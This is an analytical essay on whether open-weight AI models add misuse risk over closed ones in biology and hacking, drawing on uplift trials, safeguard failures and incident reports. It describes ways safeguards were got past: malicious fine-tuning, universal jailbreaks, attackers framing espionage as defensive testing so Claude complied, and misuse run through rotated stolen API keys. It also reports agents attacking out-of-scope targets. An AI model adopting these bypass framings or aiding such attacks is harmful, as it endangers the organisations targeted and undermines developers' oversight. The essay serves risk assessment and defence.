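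For both biology and hacking, the researchers trained the model with reinforcement learning or similar practice, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and let the model browse the web while it practised. For hacking, the model worked as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the trained model with closed and open models on tests of severe risk.

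The maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability in both areas, the level at which its risk policy calls for stronger safeguards. A model weaker than o3 is presumably below that threshold too, so this comparison is about absolute risk. The comparison with other open-weight models is about marginal risk, and there gpt-oss might add slightly to what was available in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier.

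The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the version published at a machine-learning conference the following year, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) concluded more broadly that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

The comparison with o3 alone cannot show how much harm releasing gpt-oss adds, because it measures what the models can do and not whether they refuse harmful requests. Attackers using o3 had to get past OpenAI's safeguards, while the altered gpt-oss had been trained for harmful tasks and had no operator to stop them. The comparison with other open models is better evidence of added harm, since attackers could alter those too.

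Newer open models have made the study's numbers out of date. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, as released, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model released eight months after o3. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with refusals removed or train the model for harm, so the scores may understate what a determined attacker could get from it.

GLM-5.3 weakens the old reassurance further. In the hacking half of its experiment, OpenAI gave gpt-oss hacking practice to simulate the worst an attacker might do. Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 broadly the same practice to build a product, so an attacker who downloads the model starts with that training already done.

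These newer models make the conclusion about gpt-oss easier to defend, because an attacker in late 2026 has better open models to choose from. Repeating OpenAI's experiment on GLM-5.3 would show how far that model's worst case exceeds its published scores. Comparing the result with a fixed level of danger, as well as with rival models, would reveal an increase in danger even if the rival models had improved too.

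### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the pretraining data, for example documents about making pathogens more harmful. Someone who has the weights can't restore this knowledge just by removing the model's refusals. They have to teach it to the model, which requires suitable material and enough expertise to choose it.

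In the four-stage product, filtering reduces the chance that the model completes the task, even if it is willing to help. A filtered open model might therefore match a closed one on general science benchmarks and still give much less help with a weapon.

Casper and colleagues describe promising results in biology, where several research groups significantly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous topics by filtering their training data. The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them harmful behaviour from a few examples. One team's filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also discarded many harmless documents.

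Filtering has not always worked. Wallace and colleagues found one version ineffective on gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues infer that success may depend on the details of the method. But developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used, which makes the experiments hard to compare.

Studies so far suggest that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science. It works less well on a narrow topic, perhaps because a model can infer much of it from related material. It also doesn't produce lasting changes in simpler tendencies, such as whether a model is rude or refuses harmful requests.

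Hacking knowledge is particularly difficult to filter out because what lets a model attack a program is closely tied to what lets it write or repair one. A developer that removed all of this knowledge would have a poor coding model. Whether filtering can separate the two is still an open question, so for now it offers much more protection against biological misuse than against cyberattacks.

Even in biology, a filter has to catch dangerous material in many languages among trillions of words, and larger models may learn more from the little that gets through. The developer may not discover that the filter failed until after training, when the only complete fix is to start again. Tools can also make up for missing knowledge by letting a model look up facts it hasn't memorised. OpenAI, for example, let gpt-oss browse the web in its biology test.

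Some companies also offer filters that work outside the model. Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A host could add it to screen how customers use GLM-5.3, for instance, but someone who runs the model themselves can leave the filter out.

### When closed safeguards fail

Closed developers' safeguards also fail. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports a 100 per cent success rate in finding universal jailbreaks for the leading models tested, although safety work had made the jailbreaks much harder to find. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, so it can support a long task. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of them in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

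Opus 4.7's refusals in the SaferAI test therefore do not represent closed models in general. An attacker can try several and use the one that refuses least often.

A failure involving Claude Fable 5 caused a political crisis in June 2026. Anthropic released the model on 9 June as a public version of Mythos with several layers of safeguards, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). When a filter flagged a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic also made the filters stricter than those on earlier models, blocking more harmless requests to be surer of catching dangerous ones.

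Three days after the release, Amazon told senior White House officials about a jailbreak. The White House then barred all foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew both models because the rule was too complex to comply with.

The seriousness of the jailbreak is disputed. Willison (2026) quotes an Atlantic article by Matteo Wong in which the security expert Katie Moussouris called the behaviour "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence. If she is right, the safeguards allowed defensive work that some officials considered too close to an attack, which is not really a failure. Either way, the incident shows that even with a wide safety margin, a closed model may sometimes help with requests near the line between defence and attack.

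For plainly harmful requests, a jailbreak raises the chance of getting help until the developer fixes it. As an invented example, suppose a closed model normally helps 2 per cent of malicious users, but helps 60 per cent during one week a year when a jailbreak is circulating. The yearly average is about 3 per cent, but an attacker who waits for that week has a 60 per cent chance. Anthropic's first technique achieves roughly the same rate against GLM-5.3 at any time. The developer of an open model can fix the next version, but attackers can keep using the old one.

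Anthropic's other failure lasted much longer and involved people who did not need a jailbreak. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's own account of the gap, published in August 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for.

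A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody was reviewing the traffic. Once Anthropic discovered this, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers to test a model. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

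That is reassuring but leaves some doubt. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. A real attacker would therefore have been hardest to notice in the red-teaming conversations, and staff read only 30 of those 378. Finding nothing in a random sample of 30 is compatible with a problem in up to about a tenth of the conversations, or about 36. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

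The second factor therefore depends on the access route as well as the model. During those eleven months, a tester using the public version of Claude would have met the biology filters and recorded refusals, while tens of thousands of contractors had access without those filters, so only the model's own training could prevent an answer. The closed model's marginal risk has to include everyone who could have used the contractors' route, though they were far fewer than the people who can download an open model.

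Contractors also found a second way around the filters. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few of them had obtained a key to its API and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models included Mythos Preview, with no filter blocking biological requests. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. It has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", and now thinks it more likely that similar gaps remain undiscovered.

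## Trials with people: what novices and experts gain

Capability and safeguard tests leave out the person using the model. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But the AI evaluator METR (2026) notes that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Experts write benchmark questions and include the technical details a model needs. A novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and decide whether to believe the answer.

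Researchers can measure uplift directly with a randomised trial. They randomly assign each participant to use either the model or only ordinary internet search, and set everyone the same task. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group is much more able than the other. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the estimated uplift. Researchers report it with a 95 per cent confidence interval, meaning that about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the true value if they repeated the trial many times. An interval that includes zero leaves open whether the model helped. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as its main term because not every study with that label has this design.

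### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a physical laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six people had the internet without AI. The other 77 had the internet and the leading closed models of the time, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the developers' safety filters switched off.

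Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The estimated uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with a rough confidence interval from −9 to +6. People with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with anything from models cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters to models more than doubling them.

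The trial was this imprecise because so few people in either group succeeded. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a record of accurate forecasting to predict the results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The forecasters expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed.

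There were some signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

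Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' notebooks and conversations and found an obstacle besides hands-on skill, which many people had blamed for the result. In the DNA task, participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right way to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct materials, but many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve succeeded. The success rate in the hands-on part might therefore have been as high as 41 per cent (12 of 29), rather than the 21 per cent (12 of 56) implied by the original count. The higher figure could be too optimistic, because people who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work.

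The models caused some of the wrong choices. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift.

### Novices at a computer

Novices gained much more when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In the study, 57 novices had up to 13 hours per task on eight sets of biology problems. Forty-seven had a scientific or technical background and were in either the AI group or the internet group. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI.

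AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Participants could switch freely between several closed models, so the study can't show whether one helped more than another.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49 per cent alone, while novices with AI scored 25 per cent. On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with AI still outscored experts who had only the internet. Ninety per cent of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards, but they were answering test questions, and someone who stated a harmful purpose might have met more refusals.

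Open-weight models have since beaten these results on at least one test. Novices with closed models scored 41 per cent on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, which developed the open-weight model Beam, reports scores of 48 to 61 per cent for 13 open-weight models working alone. The two studies may have used slightly different questions, but both report an expert score of about 31 per cent. If uplift depended only on test scores, a novice with one of these open models should now gain at least as much as the participants did in 2025, but nobody has checked this.

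Developers also run their own trials. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Anthropic, for example, put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections partly because of a trial of two closed models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift in that trial as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. Two models from one company can apparently give quite different uplift, but the comparison lists no confidence intervals, and Zhang and colleagues say that earlier trials of this kind often had only eight to ten participants.

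### A trial of hacking with an open model

The clearest evidence of uplift in hacking comes from a trial of an open-weight model. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They matched the participants in pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one person in each pair to use DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, while the other worked without AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical simulated network.

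Thirteen of the 20 people with AI got into the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. That is an uplift of 50 percentage points, with a rough confidence interval from 24 to 76. People with AI also averaged 15.3 valid findings, against 5.6 for the others, and scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. API charges came to about $7.50 per participant, or 5 per cent of the roughly $150 each earned.

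Yu and colleagues chose this model partly because it could do authorised attack work without frequent safety interruptions. A closed model with equal ability might have helped less if its filters had kept stopping the work. The trial had no closed-model group, so it couldn't measure that effect. It showed that people with some security experience can benefit greatly from an open model running in good agent software.

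Fifteen people with AI attacked targets outside the permitted area, compared with two without it. This drawback would also matter to criminals, because such attacks could attract attention on a real network.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports that agent software made hacking puzzles easier for a beginner to approach. It is weaker evidence than *Beyond Automation* because it did not randomly assign people to work with or without the software.

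### The nearest thing to an open-against-closed trial

Nobody appears to have published a trial that gave one group a closed model and another an open-weight model with the same benchmark score. The closest is Reflection's comparison of two open models, in which ten people used Beam and ten used Kimi K3 to write a plan for a hazardous virology task. None had a scientific background or education beyond the undergraduate level. They had five hours and could use only their assigned model.

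The average score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total. The trial is not enough to support Reflection's conclusion that neither model materially helps novices. It had no internet-only group, so it could not measure uplift over ordinary search. It was also very small. If a model enabled one novice in five to make real progress, there would still be an 11 per cent chance that none of ten participants did.

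Even if a larger trial found that Kimi K3 helped participants more than Beam, the result would be hard to explain, because the reason could be Kimi K3's broader knowledge or its weaker refusals. The two models scored within two points of each other on two tests of virology and pathogen knowledge, but Kimi K3 led by about ten points on two broader biology tests. In a separate test, Beam refused 65 per cent of dangerous biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 36 per cent.

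A trial of open against closed models could separate these explanations. For hacking, it could use GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which performed about equally on AISI's short tasks. Novices and experts would take part in separate trials, since an average over both could hide a gap that affects only one of them. Researchers would assign the participants at random to five groups:

1. Internet search only.
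2. The closed model through its public service, with refusals, filters and account bans in force.
3. The open model through a third-party host's chat page.
4. The open model on a rented server that participants must set up themselves.
5. The closed model without safeguards.

Everyone would get the same budget, and timing would start before they had a working model, so that hours spent configuring a server, finding a copy without refusals or trying jailbreaks would count as part of the task. Anyone who never got the model running would count as a failure, because leaving those people out would keep only the most skilled and make self-hosting look more useful than it is. The fifth group would show whether a difference between the public services came from the models' ability or from the closed model's protections. The tasks could be harmless substitutes, such as attacks on an isolated network.

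The trial would also have to be large. Under the four-step argument, two models give the same help, but failing to find a difference is poor evidence of that, as the wide interval in the Active Site trial shows. If about half the participants succeed, researchers would need roughly 430 people per group for a good chance of showing that two models are within ten points of each other. Paying participants $150 each in five such groups would cost about $320,000 for the novices alone. A cheaper first step would be to add a closed-model group to Yu and colleagues' trial, which could reveal a large difference but could not establish that the models give equal help.

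### Where people lose the model's help

The existing trials give some idea of where a closed product might help. Novices often fail to give the model the information it needs. In the Active Site trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although much of the work involved judging things by eye. Using the models more didn't predict success in growing cells, so the difficulty was probably in how people used them.

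Vague instructions may hurt open models more than closed ones. *NIBench* (2026) tested 19 models on brain-imaging analysis, first with a detailed procedure and then without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, closed models' scores fell by an average of 0.09 without the procedure, and open models' scores fell by 0.38. A novice, who can't write the procedure, would therefore have got much more from the closed models. But the models weren't matched on score, since all eight open models trailed every closed one even with full instructions. The two best open models had 122 billion and 27 billion parameters, compared with GLM-5.3's 753 billion, and a larger open model might do much better without the procedure.

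A product's interface can ease this problem a little by inviting users to add a photograph or answer a question about their goal. But most of the ability to make sense of a vague request comes from the model's training, so an open model that has this ability keeps it when downloaded.

Novices also struggle to spot errors. In the Scale AI study, 83 per cent of participants with AI tried to verify its answers, but many still did worse than the model alone. In the hacking trial, expert reviewers rejected about a quarter of the findings that people with AI reported. One report described a suspected weakness as an account takeover, although nobody had taken over an account.

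Search and agent features can help here because they let a model look up sources and test its own work. In one Scale AI task, the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, and the advantage of having AI disappeared, with people scoring 0.58 without AI and 0.53 with it. The researchers suspect this happened because nobody had to find the paper. If they are right, much of AI's benefit to novices comes from finding the right source, so a model with built-in search would be more useful to them than an equally capable one without it. An expert could connect an open model to a search tool in an afternoon, but a novice would probably have to find a host that already offered search.

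Sometimes the hard part is knowing when not to believe the model. In the hacking trial, the AI reported to one participant that it had run out of ways to attack. The participant asked it to keep looking, and the AI eventually got into the internal network. Another participant accepted a similar assessment and stopped. No interface can fully replace the experience needed to judge whether to continue, and a more polished one might make a wrong answer more convincing.

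Neither open-weight nor closed models provide hands-on skill. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A closed product that could comment on live video might help, but these trials did not test one.

Researchers disagree about how much the need for hands-on skill protects against biological attacks. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to harm requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. The Active Site results partly support this, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within eight weeks. But fewer than 7 per cent of the group completed all three core tasks, and Active Site had supplied the laboratory and materials.

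People with some training should lose less help than novices when they use an open model instead of a closed one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that a basic university education in biology may increase a person's uplift, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. These skills would also make them less dependent on a closed product. They could therefore gain more from AI overall than a novice does, but gain less from having access to a closed model in addition to an open one.

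### Who could run an open model

"Novice" and "expert" are too broad to show who could self-host a model. Half of Active Site's novices came from biology-related fields, while Reflection excluded people with scientific backgrounds. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Self-hosting depends mostly on technical sophistication, infrastructure and money. Prior knowledge of the field matters later, when the attacker has to use the model's answers.

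The table applies these attributes to four invented attackers and a model the size of GLM-5.3. It relies on the server costs given earlier.

| Attacker | Could they self-host? | Could they judge the answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Lone novice with little money | Probably not | Rarely |
| Biologist with no computing background | Only with help | Yes, in biology |
| Small, experienced ransomware group | Yes | Yes, in hacking |
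| State weapons programme | Yes | Yes |

Someone who can direct an attack on a company network can normally set up a rented server, so a closed model's convenience adds little for the people best able to misuse it in hacking. Expertise in biology often comes without that computing skill. A trained biologist may know exactly what to ask a model but not how to set up a server. A closed product could therefore give that biologist meaningfully more uplift than equally capable open weights, unless a colleague or a third-party host handles the computing.

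Zhang cites Anthropic as saying it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Such a programme could run an equally capable open model in private, so a closed model would add risk mainly through abilities the open one lacked.

### Agents and hosted chat pages

One objection is that these differences in convenience will soon disappear. The user needs less skill if an agent can do the whole job from one instruction. The user also doesn't need to run a server if a host offers an open model on an ordinary chat page.

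Open models can already do much of the work on computer tasks without a skilled user. When Epoch AI imitated an unsophisticated hacker, it broke into Firefox with only one opening instruction and a hosted copy of GLM-5.3. In the hacking trial, the open model made 22 valid findings on its own, more than the average participant who had its help. The Scale AI results also suggest that some novices would do better by letting the model work alone.

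Working alone, however, the same agent never reached the internal network, though 13 of the 20 people using it did. The agent kept working on one application, but when a participant's attack on that application stalled, the participant sent the model to a more promising target. Yu and colleagues also surveyed penetration testers, nearly all of them in China. Sixty said they mainly give an AI the whole goal and let it choose the steps, but 46 of those still had to intervene at times. Novices can let an agent work on its own, but they are the least able to redirect it when it gets stuck.

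Agents may change biology more slowly because somebody still has to do the laboratory work. OpenAI has begun testing how much of that work a model could do. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the closed GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out as much as it could of a simulated laboratory workflow on harmless organisms. A model that could do this with real equipment would remove part of the barrier posed by hands-on work, but only for someone with access to an automated laboratory.

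The objection is therefore strongest for hacking and for the planning stages of biology, where a hosted open model can already give a novice most of the convenience of a closed product. In those areas, the closed product's convenience alone adds little marginal risk. But a person who can't correct an agent's mistakes depends entirely on how often it succeeds unaided. As agents take over more of the work, the reliability gap that AISI found on long attacks will matter more to novices than the quality of the chat interface.

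## Monitoring and the record of real misuse

The last factor in an attacker's chance of success is whether anyone stops the attempt. The developer of a closed model is well placed to stop it because it can see users' requests, while nobody has the same view of requests to a self-hosted model.

### What an operator can do

Monitoring starts with logs of each request, which can include its text, the model's answer, the account and the IP address. The developer can review past requests only for as long as it keeps these logs. Anthropic now requires requests to Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can detect misuse, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*.

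The developer then searches for signs of misuse. Anthropic's defences against chemical and biological weapons include real-time classifiers, which can block a request before the model answers, and separate monitoring of stored conversations. This monitoring is too slow to block requests, but it can find patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 news websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. Investigators traced them to one account because their owner had registered the domains from France within ten weeks and hosted them all on the same infrastructure.

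A developer that finds an abuser can ban the account and any others linked to it. It can also ask new customers to prove who they are, although determined criminals can fake that. One group that Anthropic investigated had automated the creation of verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity checks.

Because the logs often show who the targets are, the developer can warn them. It can also give the authorities and other companies the attackers' internet addresses and the names of their malware. Others also send the developer information. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from an investigative project, All Eyes on Wagner. The developer can also change the service for everyone at once by updating its filters or withdrawing the model, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos in June.

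A third-party host could do nearly all of this for an open-weight model, but only on its own service, and a customer it bans can go to another host that sells the same model. Hosts also have to choose to monitor their customers. When Epoch AI's researchers attacked Firefox through commercial providers, none of the providers intervened.

Tse and colleagues point out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot observe how people use self-hosted copies, detect patterns of abuse or trace an attack back to a user. A corrected version reaches only users who choose to install it.

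### What Anthropic caught

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The group got Claude to comply by presenting the task as defensive security testing. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in for a handful of decisions. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. The group had broken into a small number of its targets by the time Anthropic shut it out.

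A 154-page report in September 2026 gave a much longer record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, every class of attacker Anthropic investigated was using the methods of the 2025 campaign. The table lists five of the hacking cases.

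| Attacker | Targets | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage operator | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Took email from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Companies in several industries, including software providers and their customers | Took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
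| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency |
| Russian-speaking criminal who moved from hotel bookings to AI companies | About 30 AI companies in four days, after earlier victims | Took 26 GB from one earlier victim and access keys from an AI vendor, but never reached the unreleased Claude model they wanted |
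| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations | Got inside at least 14 and took 12 to 26 GB |

All five attackers had stolen data before Anthropic stopped them, so their attacks mostly count as successes in the four-stage product. The bans prevented only further harm, though that could still be a lot, since several of the attackers were attacking dozens of victims at once.

The cases can't show how often monitoring works, because Anthropic chose its most notable and novel ones. An attacker it banned after three requests would probably not be among them.

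Monitoring has to be fast to prevent this kind of theft. In one breach, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Unless an automated check blocks the work as it happens, the attacker may have the data before anyone reads the first alert.

Stolen access also weakens bans. A customer's software identifies itself to an AI service with an API key, which works like a password. The lone hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, switching between them so that the malicious requests blended in with the customers' normal ones. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Banning the attacker's own account would not have stopped either attacker, because the requests were logged under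 innocent companies' accounts.

None of the hacking cases involved Fable or the Mythos models. Their stricter safeguards may be the reason, but attackers also had fewer chances to use them, because Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners and released Fable only in June. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

Slower projects give a developer more time to catch misuse. The operation behind the 70 news websites published at least 8,913 articles, but Anthropic removed it before it built a real audience. Biological research is slow too, so monitoring may prevent more harm there than in hacking.

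In biology, it is hard to tell what research is for. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes several scientists whose work with Claude this year could have helped develop such weapons. Anthropic could not tell whether the work was legitimate, because research that leads to a vaccine can also help someone engineer a pathogen. It shut the work down anyway, since missing a real plot could have severe consequences. Nobody can therefore say whether the scientists intended to build weapons or, if they did, how far they got. The Washington Examiner's statement that scientists used the models "to develop biological weapons" goes further than Anthropic's account. A developer that shuts down ambiguous work will stop some honest scientists, but it could not shut down such work on a self-hosted model because it would not see the users' questions.

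### Attacks with open models

The best-documented attacks with an open model used ARTEX, free agent software for finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Its developer published it in July 2026 and said it was for authorised security testing. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and a team of agents carries it out. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects either a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, or an open one, such as DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi.

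The security company CrowdStrike has tied one ARTEX campaign to a named model, DeepSeek. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used the agents with DeepSeek against more than 200 organisations. Over 11 days from 17 October, one of the group's servers attacked targets in at least 14 countries. The group broke deep into two Latin American foreign ministries, probably compromised a third, and compromised an interior ministry in the Middle East. CrowdStrike recovered the agents' transcripts because the server sometimes left them exposed to the internet. Its report cites no confirmation from a government or a victim.

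An FBI alert of 13 November, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), looked at ARTEX users more broadly. On attacker-controlled ARTEX installations, Chinese models were the most common, and the DeepSeek Flash family dominated. The FBI attributes this to the models' balance of capabilities, their fairly low cost and their lack of visible guardrails when the user describes the work as penetration testing.

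Stronger open models, such as GLM-5.3, were available to these attackers by September. Many apparently settled for a weaker one because it was cheap, complied with their requests and was good enough for their targets. That fits the hacking trial by Yu and colleagues, in which a DeepSeek Flash model greatly helped people break in.

Attackers can buy access to a DeepSeek model from DeepSeek or a third-party host instead of hosting it themselves. The provider could then, in principle, notice and ban them. Some misuse of open models may therefore be easier to monitor than one might expect, given that anyone can download the models.

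The link to an open model is weaker for the other attacks in the alert. Attackers using ARTEX took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. An attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 customer accounts. The FBI links both attacks to ARTEX but doesn't name a model, so an open model is only the most likely guess, based on what ARTEX users usually choose.

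Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). It largely attributed attackers' greater speed and lower costs to software such as ARTEX, combined with cheap open models "or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell stolen or unauthorised access to models, including closed ones, so the rise does not measure the misuse of open models alone.

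Even the buyer may not know which model they are using. Anthropic investigated one reseller that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The automated attacks were noisy and easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier.

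On 5 December, the FBI extended its warning to the whole class of automated attack software. It said AI-enabled campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. The FBI did not identify the attackers or the targeted agencies (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The US cybersecurity agency CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. The FBI gave no count of incidents and said that people still choose the targets and supervise the tools (ThreatRoundup, 2026, *FBI*). It published 102 internet addresses to help defenders spot attacks (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*).

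The wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October 2026, which some people called "Black October", is even weaker evidence. It included a flaw called PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a software development platform, and it strained the specialists who respond to security emergencies. But disclosing a flaw means announcing that it exists, which defenders often do so that others can fix it. The number of disclosures doesn't show how many flaws attackers used, let alone which model found them.

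In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (2026), McCarthy and Ramati of the security company Wiz use the same name for something else: nine incidents at platforms for AI developers, which they link to attacks by AI agents. They also report "explosive growth" in successful attacks of this kind. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, but Google's threat researchers also saw state-backed and criminal groups adopting teams of agents, according to Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026). Wiz works with those researchers, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

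### Why the counts cannot be compared

A reader of Anthropic's reports might conclude that attackers mainly use Claude. But Anthropic finds Claude in its cases because it searches its own logs. The number of known cases depends on both the amount of misuse and the chance that somebody notices it:

**known cases = actual cases × chance that someone detects and reports each one**

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers misuse a closed model 100 times and its developer reports half of the cases. They misuse an open model 1,000 times, and investigators report 5 per cent of the cases. The public record then shows 50 cases for each model, even though attackers misused the open one ten times as often.

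The same problem affects comparisons between closed developers. A developer that monitors poorly or publishes nothing will appear to have less misuse than one that monitors closely and reports what it finds.

Investigators who study open models depend heavily on attackers' mistakes. CrowdStrike could read Vapor Panda's transcripts because of an exposed server, and McCarthy and Ramati reconstructed both sides of one attack from an operator's leaked logs. More careful attackers leave less evidence. A victim can often recover the commands an intruder ran, but the commands seldom show which model wrote them.

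The FBI's findings on ARTEX allow a fairer comparison than developers' reports do. The chance of finding an exposed installation should be about the same whether the attacker connected Claude or DeepSeek, so the dominance of DeepSeek Flash probably isn't just a result of which developers monitored their users. The findings still cover only the users of one program, and probably the more careless ones. They also don't show what those users would have chosen if closed developers had not banned people. Someone who lost a Claude account in September and connected DeepSeek in October would appear in the data as a DeepSeek user.

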